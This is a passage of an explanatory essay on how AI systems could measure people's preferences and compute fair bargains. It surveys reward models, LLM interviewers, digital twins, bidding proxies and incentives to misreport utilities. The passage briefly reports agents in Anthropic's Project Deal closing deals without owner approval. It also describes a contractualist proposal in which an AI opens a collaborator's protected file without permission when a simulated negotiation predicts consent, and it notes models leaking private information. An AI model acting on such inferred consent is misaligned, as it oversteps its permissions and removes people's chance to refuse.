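To bargain, an AI would need to adapt to each person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model given only examples of a new person's choices can't adapt correctly to every possible person. Adding response times solves this problem if people follow the drift-diffusion model, but the method averages over several people with identical preferences.

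Kaufmann and colleagues tested real response times from 227 crowdworkers who had compared language models' answers. Their method ranks each worker's comparisons from fastest to slowest, to allow for differences in speed between workers, and treats faster choices as stronger preferences. The times were useless as a measure of preference strength, probably because the workers also had to fill in ratings and write justifications for each comparison, which hid any relation between time and preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits* also warns that crowdworkers' attention varies, so the method might work better with simpler tasks.

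When Kaufmann and colleagues treated comparisons on which workers agreed as stronger preferences, the score on a separate benchmark rose by 3.0 percentage points. Asking workers whether a preference was slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. But agreement is a poor guide to how much any one person cares. If someone badly wants something that nobody else wants, this measure would record their preference as weak.

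### Reward models as utilities

Developers mainly use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives each possible answer a score. They fit the model so that the differences between scores predict people's choices under the Bradley–Terry rule, and then train a language model to write answers that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The scores are formally cardinal utilities, so an AI could use them directly in the Nash product.

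However, people usually compare each pair of answers only once, so nobody observes how consistently they would choose one answer over the other. The size of the difference in reward between the two answers then depends on how the reward model generalises from other pairs.

Whitfill and Slocum give a more general reason for doubt. They prove that no algorithm that uses only rankings of answers can always find the best language model among those available. Suppose two models differ on just two prompts. The first model answers a medical question better, and the second writes a better poem. One user cares more about the medical question and another cares more about the poem, but both rank the answers to each prompt the same way. An algorithm that uses only these rankings gets the same data from both users, so it must recommend the same model to both, which is the wrong model for one of them.

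The five versions of Ben, who all ranked the splits of the hours in the same order, posed the same problem. The proof assumes that people's answers reflect a fixed ranking. If answers are noisy and people answer the same questions often enough, how often they choose each option contains information about the strength of their preferences, but only as far as the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry rule hold.

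Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask people how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one (their willingness to pay, or WTP). They hired five labellers, who gave more than 25,000 such judgments. The labellers reported that this took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than just choosing an answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained only on choices. This shows that the amounts are more than noise, although some advantage was expected because only the first model had seen any amounts.

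A better test for bargaining is whether the amounts add up correctly. In 401 cases, labellers judged pairs of answers to three prompts, then said which of two models they preferred overall. The models differed only on those prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the labeller's preferred model in 90 percent of cases, and training on choices did so in 83 percent. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 92 percent and training on choices in 33 percent. These labellers' amounts therefore contained information about trade-offs that their choices did not.

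In ordinary training, the model trained on amounts gave the preferred answer about as often as the other model, at 51.6 and 51.1 percent respectively. When the researchers weighted each case by willingness to pay, the rates were 56.7 and 52.8 percent. The model trained on amounts thus did better on the answers that labellers cared about and worse on matters of style.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the Bradley–Terry rule must be wrong because the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. This argument is weak because the rule requires logistic noise within each comparison but doesn't restrict how utility differences vary across comparisons.

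The labellers in these experiments stated what they would pay but didn't pay anything. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing Murphy and colleagues' comparison of hypothetical and actual payments, but the typical ratios in that comparison don't show whether a person overstates the value of some outcomes more than others. When several labellers judged the same small set of examples, they agreed only about 67 percent of the time.

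Whitfill and Slocum also aim to optimise for a single preference, that of the model's developer, so they don't have to combine different people's preferences. They divide each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, then train one model on all the results. An AI that computed a bargain would have to learn a separate reward model for each labeller. This might be feasible with about 5,000 judgments per person, but few people outside a paid study would provide that many.

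### Separating goals from mistakes

All these methods assume that people tend to choose what they want. If labellers consistently choose the more flattering of two answers, a reward model will give flattery a high score. The labellers may value flattery, or they may be making a mistake they would regret if someone pointed it out.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can't determine what a person wants. They describe a person as a combination of a goal and a *planner*, the process that turns the goal into actions. Many combinations produce the same behaviour. Suppose Ben always chooses the pool over the car park. He may want the pool and be good at getting what he wants, want the car park but always act against that goal, or have no preference and choose the pool out of habit. In a bargain, the AI would count the pool as a gain for him in the first case,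 the car park in the second, and neither in the third.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't rule out all the strange explanations for being complicated, because some are about as simple as any explanation can be. If there is a short description of Ben's behaviour, we can explain that behaviour just as briefly by assuming that he is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what he does. The true explanation has to describe both his goals and his biases, so it is probably more complicated.

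Despite this result, other people may still be able to tell what Ben wants. People infer each other's goals all the time, and Armstrong and Mindermann think this is possible because people share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong later proposed taking such assumptions from people's own judgments, such as their regret about a choice. An AI could then treat Ben's choice of flattery as a mistake if he says on reflection that he would have preferred the honest answer.

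Another reply is that a few assumptions about rationality may be enough to learn the rest from data. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tested this in simulations, where they knew the true goals. They either gave the algorithm some tasks with known goals or had it start by assuming that people are nearly rational, and it then learned how the simulated people planned. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the algorithm learned only an approximate model of their planning, which lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, designers would still need to build some knowledge of human biases into such systems.

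Inferences from response times also depend on assumptions of this kind. The theorem of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues allows for any shape of noise but requires the noise to average out to zero. If Ben quickly and consistently picks the worse option because he has misunderstood what the pool would cost him, both his choices and his response times will suggest a strong preference for it. The AI would have to talk to him to find out about the misunderstanding.

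## Language models that interview people or predict their utilities

A language model could have that conversation with Ben, or it could predict what he would have said. An interview takes up Ben's time and may influence his answers. A prediction requires nothing from him, but it may be more accurate about people like Ben in general than about Ben himself.

### Choosing the questions

In early experiments, researchers simply told a model to ask informative questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, called their method generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the version, it asked them to judge examples, answer yes-or-no questions or answer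 open questions. It then predicted how they would judge new cases.

Some of the 388 participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of being interviewed. GPT-4 made better predictions from its interviews than from these paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and interviews with yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs on all three topics. People seem to find it hard to state their criteria in advance. For example, one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu".

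GATE predicts yes-or-no judgments, not utilities. Newer systems keep a numerical estimate of the person's utility function and update it after every answer. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes one for choosing investments. It starts with 200 guesses at how much weight a person gives to each goal, such as avoiding risk, and assigns each guess a probability. When the person answers a question, guesses that fit the answer become more probable and the others become less probable.

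Suppose an AI has only two guesses about Ben, which it considers equally likely. Either he gives salmon a weight of 0.7 and cost a weight of 0.3, or the reverse. It asks him to choose between a plan that is best for salmon and worst on cost, and a plan that is the opposite. The two plans differ by 0.4 in utility under both guesses. GUIDE applies the Bradley–Terry rule after dividing such differences by 0.5, so Ben should pick the plan he prefers with probability

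1 / (1 + e^(−0.4/0.5)) ≈ 0.69

If he picks the salmon plan, the probability of the first guess rises from 0.50 to 0.69.

GUIDE calculates how much each possible question would reduce its uncertainty on average, then asks the one with the largest reduction. Statisticians call this average reduction the *expected information gain*. It is zero for a question that Ben would answer the same way under both guesses.

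GUIDE also handles remarks in ordinary language. A language model scores how strongly each remark counts for or against each goal. The program then uses these scores to adjust the probabilities of the guesses by a limited amount. If someone states an absolute rule, such as never investing in tobacco, GUIDE stores it separately because no set of weights could express it.

The language model thus translates, while a formula estimates the utilities. One reason to divide the work this way is that a language model's uncertainty is hard to measure. *BED-LLM* (2025), which also chooses questions by expected information gain, describes how hard it is to make the predicted gain match the model's actual uncertainty after an answer. Data from real people also provide some support for the division. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026)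 fitted a linear utility function to each person's answers to about 40 questions. Among people who had also explained their answers in writing, the function correctly predicted 82.3 percent of choices on new questions. Language models that read the answers and explanations predicted at most 79.2 percent correctly. But people who dropped out did so after about eight questions on average, so many may not have the patience for 40.

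GUIDE has so far interviewed only simulated investors. Its recommendations were better than those of earlier methods after the first few questions, but mixing question types made its later estimates less stable. A bigger problem for bargaining is that GUIDE measures uncertainty about how a person *ranks* the options and stops when the ranking has settled. The five versions of Ben in the first example all rank the splits of the hours identically, so GUIDE would stop without telling them apart, even though the Nash solution gives Ben between 25 and 50 hours depending on the version. An AI that computes bargains should choose questions by how much they reduce its uncertainty about the bargained outcome. For instance, it could ask Ben whether his first 25 hours are worth as much to him as the other 75.

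The order of questions may matter too. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) took complete profiles of film viewers and deleted one fact at a time, starting with the most specific. For each deleted fact, a model wrote a question that would recover it. Another model, trained on these questions in reverse order, learned to ask about genres before directors.

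Some people find out what they want only when they see a proposal. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, simulated this with start times for ten San Francisco schools, with 59,049 possible schedules. Language models played parents and principals, each with a hidden utility function. An AI assistant found the stakeholder's best schedule in 65 percent of conversations. It succeeded in only 17 percent when it had to answer after a single message, even though the stakeholder tried to include everything relevant in that message. Such conversations could help find the ideal point for the KS solution, since few people could name their best schedule unaided.

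### Bidding on someone's behalf

Auctions of several items pose a similar measurement problem, because a bundle may be worth more or less to a bidder than the combined value of its separate items. Six items make 63 possible bundles, too many to ask about one by one. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) gave each bidder a *proxy*, a program that questions the bidder and then bids for them.

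The proxies can ask three kinds of question. In a *value question*, the proxy asks what a bundle is worth to the bidder, for example a scooter and a bike together. In a *demand question*, it states prices and asks whether the bidder is happy with a proposed bundle or would prefer another. In an *open question*, it asks the bidder to describe what they need. The auctioneer calculates prices and a division of the items from the bids. If a bidder is unhappy with the result, their proxy revises its bid and the auctioneer calculates again.

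An older type of proxy learns only from direct answers. When a bidder wants a bundle, the proxy asks for the bundle's value, then checks for each item whether removing that item would lower the value. The more advanced language-model proxies also infer the value of every bundle they have not asked about. They multiply these inferred values by 0.75, because an overestimate could drive up prices and make the bidder pay more for a bundle than it is worth to them.

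| Proxy | Interactions with each bidder before the auction reaches 75% of the highest possible total value |
|---|---|
| Older method | 10 |
| Language model, no inferred values | about 10 |
| Language model with inferred values | 4 |
| The same, with an open question at the start | 2 |

Huang and colleagues describe the results as approximately efficient with up to five times fewer queries. The number of interactions drops from ten to two, but only for reaching a division that still misses a quarter of the possible value. The older method eventually finds the best division, as does a hybrid that begins with a conversation and then switches to the older method. However, the hybrid needs about ten more interactions than the older method to learn a bidder's values exactly. Conversation seems to be a good way to approximate those values quickly but a poor way to settle the details.

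All 27 bidders were simulations. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote a description of each bidder's tastes and used that description to answer questions. The same model also ran the proxies. Real people may describe their needs less clearly, and Huang and colleagues assumed every answer was truthful.

The cut to 75 percent is sensible in an auction but could distort a bargain. If the AI cut all of Ben's values equally, the outcome would stay the same, but these proxies cut only the values they infer. Suppose Ben values every hour equally and has told his proxy only what all 100 hours are worth. The proxy correctly infers that 50 hours are worth half as much, then lowers this to 37.5 percent of the total. A coin toss for all 100 hours still counts as 50 percent. If the AI allows lotteries, both bargaining solutions will choose the toss over an even split.

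### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested proxies that traded people's actual belongings. In December 2025, the company's Claude model interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each agent then had $100 to spend in an online market, where it negotiated with the other agents and could not consult its owner. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

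Most participants were satisfied, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service. But one man ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had worked out what he liked, but not how little he would gain from a second one. Similarly, the gambler had almost no use for another copy of his favourite book. An interviewer therefore has to ask what people already have as well as what they like.

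Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, but nobody carried out the deals from those. In two of them, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger model used in the real market. Across all four versions, Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku agents, and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, one person's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when the seller's agent ran on Opus and $38 when it ran on Haiku.

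The participants did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku.

The agents worked from the same interviews in every version, so the price gap came from how well they negotiated rather than how well anyone had measured preferences. An AI that calculated a bargain from everyone's utilities would avoid this gap, but a similar one could arise if some people had better interviewers than others. If people can't tell that their agent got them a bad price, they may not notice that an interviewer has misjudged their utilities either.

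### Learning from a negotiation

An AI can also learn about preferences by listening to people negotiate. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026), Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues had language models play six parties who disagreed about a planned sports facility. The parties had to settle five issues, and only three of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to all six.

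A language model first reduces each remark to a topic and an attitude, for example that the speaker cares about the environment. The method then updates the probabilities of its guesses about how much weight the speaker gives each goal, assuming that people mention a goal in proportion to its weight. Suppose it has two equally likely guesses about Ben, one that he gives salmon a weight of 0.5 and the other that he gives it 0.2. If he says that salmon matters to him, the first guess becomes 2.5 times as likely as the second, with a probability of 71 percent. The offers people make change the probabilities in a similar way.

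Estimating scores from both remarks and offers, rather than from offers alone, lowered the mean squared error from 189 to 159. A language model that guessed the scores directly had an error of 163, so most of the gain seems to come from using the conversation at all. For the mayor, however, estimates from offers alone were better. All six parties reached agreement in 62 percent of negotiations when every party used the method, and in 37 percent when none of them estimated preferences explicitly.

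Konishi and colleagues assume that the parties speak sincerely, but negotiators often have reason not to. The method also does not estimate what each party would get without a deal, which both bargaining solutions require and which negotiators are most likely to hide.

A model that knows what people want may still use that knowledge badly. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had language models negotiate car sales with ten terms, including price, delivery time and warranty. In some negotiations, one side or both received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The models' written reasoning showed that they identified these priorities early and correctly. But when only the seller had the list, the seller did worse than with no information, and the buyer did better.

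The informed sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without getting enough in return. Final agreements depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much the two sides cared about each term. Requiring the models to write down what they would give and ask for before each offer did not make the final deals more efficient. These results are a reason for an AI that serves several people to pass the estimated utilities to a program that maximises the Nash product, instead of having language models negotiate a deal.

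### Answering in someone's place

A language model can answer some questions on a person's behalf, so that the person has fewer to answer. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on university course assignment. Each simulated student filled in a standard form and wrote one description of their preferences. A language model read the description and answered many questions about which of two schedules the student would prefer. Another program learned the student's values from these answers.

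The schedules that students received were worth 19.3 percent more to them than schedules based on the form alone. Asking the students 20 such questions directly produced a 14.2 percent gain in the same simulation. However, the learned values explained only 22 percent of the variation in what different schedules were worth to a student. That was enough to find a good schedule when every course had unlimited places, but computing a bargain would also require knowing how much worse the other schedules were.

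Other researchers skip the questions and build a *digital twin*, a model that answers as a particular person would, based on an interview or survey. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The twins matched people's survey answers about 69 percent of the time. The people matched their own answers 81 percent of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the twins were 85 percent as accurate. But a model given only basic demographic facts was 71 percent as accurate by the same measure, because many people give similar answers.

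A stricter test is whether twins' answers reproduce the differences between people. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with their twins on 164 measures from 19 studies. The correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was only about 0.2 on average, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's. Models are much better at predicting averages across groups. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues reported that GPT-4's predictions of average effects in 70 American survey experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects.

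Accurate averages are of little use for a bargain, because the parties gain by trading things they value differently. Ana and Ben were sharing a cabin, a boat and a van. Ana gave them 50, 20 and 30 points, and Ben gave them 40, 50 and 10. If an AI predicts the average of 45, 35 and 20 for both of them, it may give Ana the boat and a third of the cabin, and Ben the van and the rest of the cabin. By the predicted points, this division is optimal and worth 50 to each of them. By their real points, it is worth only 36.7 to each, compared with 63.3 for the division computed from their own answers.

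A longer conversation may not solve the problem. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 people for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 questions about moral and social dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers.

| What the prediction used | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The full interview | 40.0% |
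| No information about the person | 39.2% |
| The most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |

Another model checked the errors on multiple-choice questions and, in 85 percent of cases, found nothing in the transcript that would have pointed to the person's actual choice. The same transcripts did help predict people's Myers–Briggs personality types. The interviewer had asked about ten broad areas of psychology, and the answers apparently showed what people were like but not how they would resolve a conflict between two values. Ana could talk about her childhood on the farm for an hour without mentioning how many salmon she would give up for a lower flood risk. GATE's questions, by contrast, were about the decisions it had to predict.

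### Prices from a language model

In 2023 James Brand, Ayelet Israeli and Donald Ngwe found that GPT's estimates of people's willingness to pay for consumer products were realistic and similar to those from studies of people. But these estimates were averages, so they don't show whether a model can estimate how much one person would pay.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether a model's estimates for one person agree with each other. Six models read a short description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences and estimated the most this person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model estimates that Ben would pay at most $300 for one room and $240 for another, and both are priced at $200. These estimates imply that he would like the two offers equally if the second room were $60 cheaper.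 The researchers also asked the models for this price change directly and compared their answers with the change implied by the estimates.

The models' answers were often inconsistent. For each set of questions, Ford and colleagues looked for the utility function that best fit all the answers. For flights and apartments, the best fit was typically off by between 1.6 and 6.1 percent of the price, depending on the model. For hotels, it was off by between 18.9 and 44.9 percent. In up to one in eight comparisons, a model's two methods favoured opposite offers. These figures come from averages over 15 answers to each question, and the errors were too consistent for random variation to explain them.

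People are inconsistent about money too. They often ask more to sell something than they would pay to buy it. Ford and colleagues did not ask any people the same questions, so the models may be no less consistent than the travellers they stand in for. But an AI that used the models' estimates in a bargain would have to decide which kind of question to trust, and that choice could change who gets what. Even if a model's answers were all consistent, they could still be wrong about Ben's preferences.

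### Simulating the whole bargain

Some researchers want models to predict what people would agree to, as well as what each of them wants. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from contractualism, the view that we should act in ways that everyone affected would agree to under fair conditions. They suggest treating the Nash solution as the ideal agreement. Since finding it is usually too expensive, an AI should choose among cheaper methods, such as following a rule, simulating a negotiation or consulting people. They propose choosing the method with the highest expected value of

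(product of everyone's gains) − (cost of using the method)

For example, an AI may need a protected file from a research collaborator who cannot be reached. Under a rule against opening other people's files without permission, the AI would quickly decide not to open it. If opening the file would also benefit the collaborator, a simulated negotiation may indicate that they would have agreed.

In an experiment with 240 such cases, models that followed rules used little computation but often gave the wrong answer when breaking the rule would have benefited everyone. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right but used the most computation. Models that first chose which method to apply used an intermediate amount of computation and were also accurate on the easy cases. However, the researchers wrote the cases and defined the correct answer as what a simulated bargain should reach.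 The experiment shows that models can follow this kind of reasoning when told to, but not that real collaborators would accept the result.

The formula is also flawed because it depends on the unit chosen for each person's utility, which the Nash solution does not. Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten leaves the Nash solution unchanged, but it makes the product of gains ten times as large while the cost stays the same, so the AI would spend more effort on the decision. Someone therefore has to fix a unit for each person's utility before the product can be compared with a cost.

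Training can make models better at reaching agreement without making them better at representing people. In *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina et al., 2026), two copies of a model discussed invented dilemmas while playing opposed characters, such as one who wants to cut costs and another who wants the highest quality. Another model scored the agreements, and talks that failed scored zero. The trained model became better at resolving conflicts. But nobody had measured the characters' utilities, so the model could earn a high score even if its character gave in too easily. If such a model represented Ben in a simulated bargain, it might accept a deal that Ben would refuse.

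### Influence, privacy and consent

An interviewer can influence people through the wording of its questions, the goals it mentions and the arguments it makes. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing people whom GPT-4 had interviewed with people who had written a paragraph without its help. About the same share of each group answered yes to each test question. This is mildly reassuring, but the shares could also have stayed the same if the interviews had pushed people in opposite directions. The conversations were also short, and the model was not trying to persuade anyone.

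In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people use an AI writing assistant that favoured one side to write about whether social media is good for society. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. An interviewer could do the same to Ana if it kept suggesting answers about the salmon.

One safeguard is to ask everyone the same published questions, so that outsiders can check them for bias. This may reduce accuracy only slightly. Twenty-six of the people Su and colleagues interviewed answered both four fixed questions and follow-up questions that the model had tailored to them. The model predicted correctly 40.2 percent of the time with the tailored questions and 39.4 percent with the fixed ones. But neither set of questions helped much, so fixed questions could still do noticeably worse than tailored ones in an interview that works.

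Another safeguard is to estimate utilities outside the language model, as Tiwari and colleagues do with GUIDE. GUIDE records every answer, and an auditor can inspect how it selects questions and updates its estimates. An auditor could also see the subtler influence of the survey data GUIDE starts with. These data describe people similar to the person being interviewed, so GUIDE needs fewer questions. But if Ben is unusual and stops early, his estimated utilities will stay close to the group's, and the bargain will partly reflect other people's preferences instead of his.

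Privacy is a particular problem when one AI interviews all the parties. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models that had to serve several users and keep some information from some of them, and found that the models revealed more private information as the conversations went on. In a bargain, if Ana learns that Ben would get almost nothing without an agreement, she can hold out for more. Each person could instead have a separate interviewer that passes only utilities to the program that computes the bargain. Ana's interviewer would then have no information about Ben to reveal, although she might still guess something about him from the final outcome.

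Someone can build a digital twin of a person from their old messages or survey answers without telling them, which denies them the chance to refuse that an interview would give. Even willing participants may not know what they are agreeing to. The agents in Project Deal closed deals without asking the employees to approve them, and Anthropic says it does not think agents should be deployed this way in the real world. Su and colleagues argue that nobody should leave value-laden decisions to a model that imitates a person.

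The best argument for prediction is that an AI acting for millions of people can't interview all of them about everything, and those it hasn't interviewed would be worse off if it left them out than if it used a rough estimate of their utilities. The AI could show Ben the few estimates that most affect his share and let him correct them. This would catch mistakes like the snowboard and give him some say over how the AI represents him, but it would also show him which numbers to exaggerate to get a larger share.

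## Incentives to misstate one's utilities

If Ben knows how the AI calculates the bargain, he can get more hours by lying. When Ana's utility is linear and Ben's is the square root of his share, honest answers give him 33.3 hours under the Nash solution and 38.2 under KS. If he answers as someone with linear utility would, he gets 50 under both. For instance, he could say that a coin toss between 0 and 100 hours is worth 50 hours to him, when he would accept 25. Checking his answers for consistency wouldn't expose the lie, because an honest person with linear utility would give the same answers.

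### Why a straight line is the best lie

Suppose the AI assumes that an extra hour is never worth more than the one before, so it accepts only utility curves that are straight or flatten out. Let Ana report x^a for her share x, and let Ben report (1 − x)^b for his, where a and b are at most 1. The Nash product peaks when

Ben's share = b / (a + b)

This rises with b whatever Ana reports, so Ben should choose b = 1, a straight line. Ana should choose a = 1 for the same reason.

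| Ben reports | Ana reports | Ben's hours, Nash | Ben's hours, KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | Linear | 33.3 | 38.2 |
| Square root | Square root | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Linear | Linear | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Linear | Square root | 66.7 | 61.8 |

The argument also works for curves that are not powers. At the Nash solution, one more hour makes the same percentage difference to both people's reported utilities. For a share s, this percentage is proportional to u′(s)/u(s), where u′ is the slope of the curve. If a curve starts at 0 and never gets steeper, then u(s) is at least s × u′(s), so

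u′(s) / u(s) ≤ 1/s

A straight line reaches this limit at every share. No other permitted report makes an extra hour look more important to Ben, so none gets him more hours. The straight line is also his best report under KS. If all 100 hours are worth 1, no permitted curve lies below the straight line, so no other report makes Ben appear to need more hours to reach a given fraction of his best outcome.

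*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) proved the result for the Nash solution and a single good. *Concavifiability and constructions of concave utility functions* (Kannai, 1977) showed that with several goods, when everyone's ranking of the possible bundles is known, each person does best to report the least curved utility function that fits their ranking.

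If Ana and Ben both follow this advice, the AI divides the hours 50/50, as it would have if it hadn't asked about curvature. Ana gets 16.7 fewer hours than in the honest Nash solution, and she can't lie in return because her utility is already linear. Ben's lie leads to the split that his strength of preference would justify if he values every hour equally and is only cautious about gambles, but not if he gets less from each additional hour. The AI can't tell which is the case.

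Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, shows why restricting the curves matters. If people may also claim that later hours are worth more than earlier ones, nobody has a report that is best whatever the other person does. In Gómez's version, the AI tosses a coin for all the hours if the reports make the set of possible splits non-convex. Lying can then lead to any split that both people like at least as much as the toss, so Ben could end up with anything from 25 to 50 hours.

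Reporting first also becomes an advantage. Suppose Ana commits to claiming that 75 hours are only half as good to her as 100. The Nash solution always gives each person at least half of their highest reported utility, so Ben must leave her 75 hours or face the coin toss. He truly values the remaining 25 hours as much as the toss, so he can't do better than the toss.

When the options are separate plans, there may be no natural restriction on people's answers. Suppose a library, a pool and a car park are worth 1, 2/3 and 0 to Ben, and 0, 0.8 and 1 to Ana, and no agreement is worth 0 to either. If both answer honestly, the Nash solution is the pool. If Ben claims that the pool is worth only 0.3 to him, the solution becomes a lottery with a 71 percent chance of the pool and a 29 percent chance of the library. The lottery's true value to him is 0.76, up from 0.67 for the pool. But if he claims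 a value below 0.2, the solution becomes a coin toss between the library and the car park, which is worth only 0.5 to him.

### Lying about the ranking

When there are several goods to divide, people can also lie about which ones they prefer. Again, no report is best whatever the others say, but in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) identified some of the outcomes that can occur when each person's lie is the best reply to the other's. He proved that, for a class of bargaining solutions that includes Nash and KS, these outcomes include every division that a market could produce from the two people's true utilities if both had the same budget and prices adjusted until demand equaled supply.

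In the example of the cabin, boat and van, Ana's true points are 50, 20 and 30, and Ben's are 40, 50 and 10. If each has a budget of 50, the market prices are about 35 for the cabin, 44 for the boat and 21 for the van. Ana buys the van and 82.5 percent of the cabin, and Ben buys the rest. In the bargain, both can report these prices as their points. Both solutions then leave Ben at least half of his reported total, so Ana can only get things that together cost at most 50 at these prices. She can't do better than what she would have bought, and neither can Ben. Their identical reports leave many divisions tied, so Sobel's game also lets people say how to break ties.

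This is the same division the Nash solution gives when both people report honestly, because their true utilities are linear. With honest reports, the KS solution would have left Ana only two thirds of the cabin. Curvature in their utilities would not affect the market division, because what people buy depends only on how they rank the bundles.

*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extended the result to any number of people who start with their own goods, and to every bargaining solution that is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than disagreement would. A similar result holds for public goods such as flood protection, where each person pays a personal price that reflects how much they value the good. So if people lie in this way, it may not matter whether the AI uses the Nash or KS solution.

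That would be a fairly benign outcome, but it isn't guaranteed. Other combinations of lies can also be best replies to each other, and some lead to inefficient outcomes. People would also have to guess what others will report.

### Lying about the disagreement point and the ideal

Under both solutions, Ben can gain by claiming that he would do well without an agreement. If utilities are linear and Ana honestly reports a disagreement point of zero, each extra hour he claims gets him another half hour. But if both lie, their claims may add up to more than 100 hours. The AI then finds no agreement that seems acceptable to both, so it works for neither.

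This risk may not deter them. Suppose Ben thinks Ana is equally likely to claim any number of hours from 0 to 100. If he claims a fraction f of the hours, he can expect an average share of

(1 − f)(1 + 3f) / 4

His average is highest at f = 1/3. By claiming 33 hours instead of none, he raises it from 25 hours to 33, even though the chance of no agreement rises from zero to one third. If a breakdown were also as bad for him as losing 25 hours, he would claim only 17.

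Under KS, he can also get more hours by exaggerating his ideal, just as he did when the AI overestimated it by mistake.

Asking simpler questions does not always prevent lying. Aziz and Brown (2020) proved in *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* that people can manipulate the Nash solution even when every item is worth either 0 or 1 to them. In their example, five people share five items, and each person's shares must add up to one item. Persons 1 and 2 want only item 1, persons 3 and 4 want only item 2, and person 5 wants any of the other three. Without an agreement, everyone gets a fifth of each item. The Nash solution gives persons 1 and 2 half of item 1 each.

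Now person 2 pretends to want item 2 as well. This raises their apparent disagreement utility from 1/5 to 2/5, because they would get a fifth of each of two items they seem to want. The Nash solution gives the first four people equal gains g over disagreement, and they share two items, so

3 × (1/5 + g) + (2/5 + g) = 2, so g = 1/4

Persons 1, 3 and 4 each get 9/20 of the item they want. That leaves person 2 with 11/20 of item 1, up from half, and a bit of item 2, which they don't care about.

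If the AI multiplied people's utilities without subtracting a disagreement point, nobody could gain by lying in this 0-or-1 setting. But people can sometimes gain by lying when they can say how much better their favourite items are. In another example, someone values one item at 10 and the other four at 1 each. If she claims the four are worth 8 each, her true utility rises from 10 to about 10.4.

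### Bidding for the chance to dictate

The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure makes honesty the best policy by having people pay a random price that their answer can't affect. In a bargain without payments, this is not an option. Moulin (1984), in *Implementing the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution*, instead designed a game that leads people to the KS outcome without anyone reporting a utility. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, describe the version for two people:

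1. Ana and Ben each bid a probability of breakdown.
2. Whoever bids lower becomes the leader and proposes an agreement.
3. The other person accepts it or tries to dictate the outcome. The attempt fails with the probability that the leader bid, and then there is no agreement.

Suppose Ana leads with a bid of q. Ben could dictate and get all the hours with probability 1 − q, so she must offer him a utility of at least 1 − q. A higher bid would let her offer him less but would also make it easier for him to underbid her and lead.

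If Ben's utility is the square root of his share, both bid 38.2 percent. Whoever leads has to offer the other person 61.8 percent of that person's highest utility, and can keep 61.8 percent of their own. This is the KS solution, with 61.8 hours for Ana and 38.2 for Ben. If Ana bid 50 percent, Ben could bid 45, take the lead and offer her only 55 hours. If she bid 30 percent, she would lead but have to give him 49 hours.

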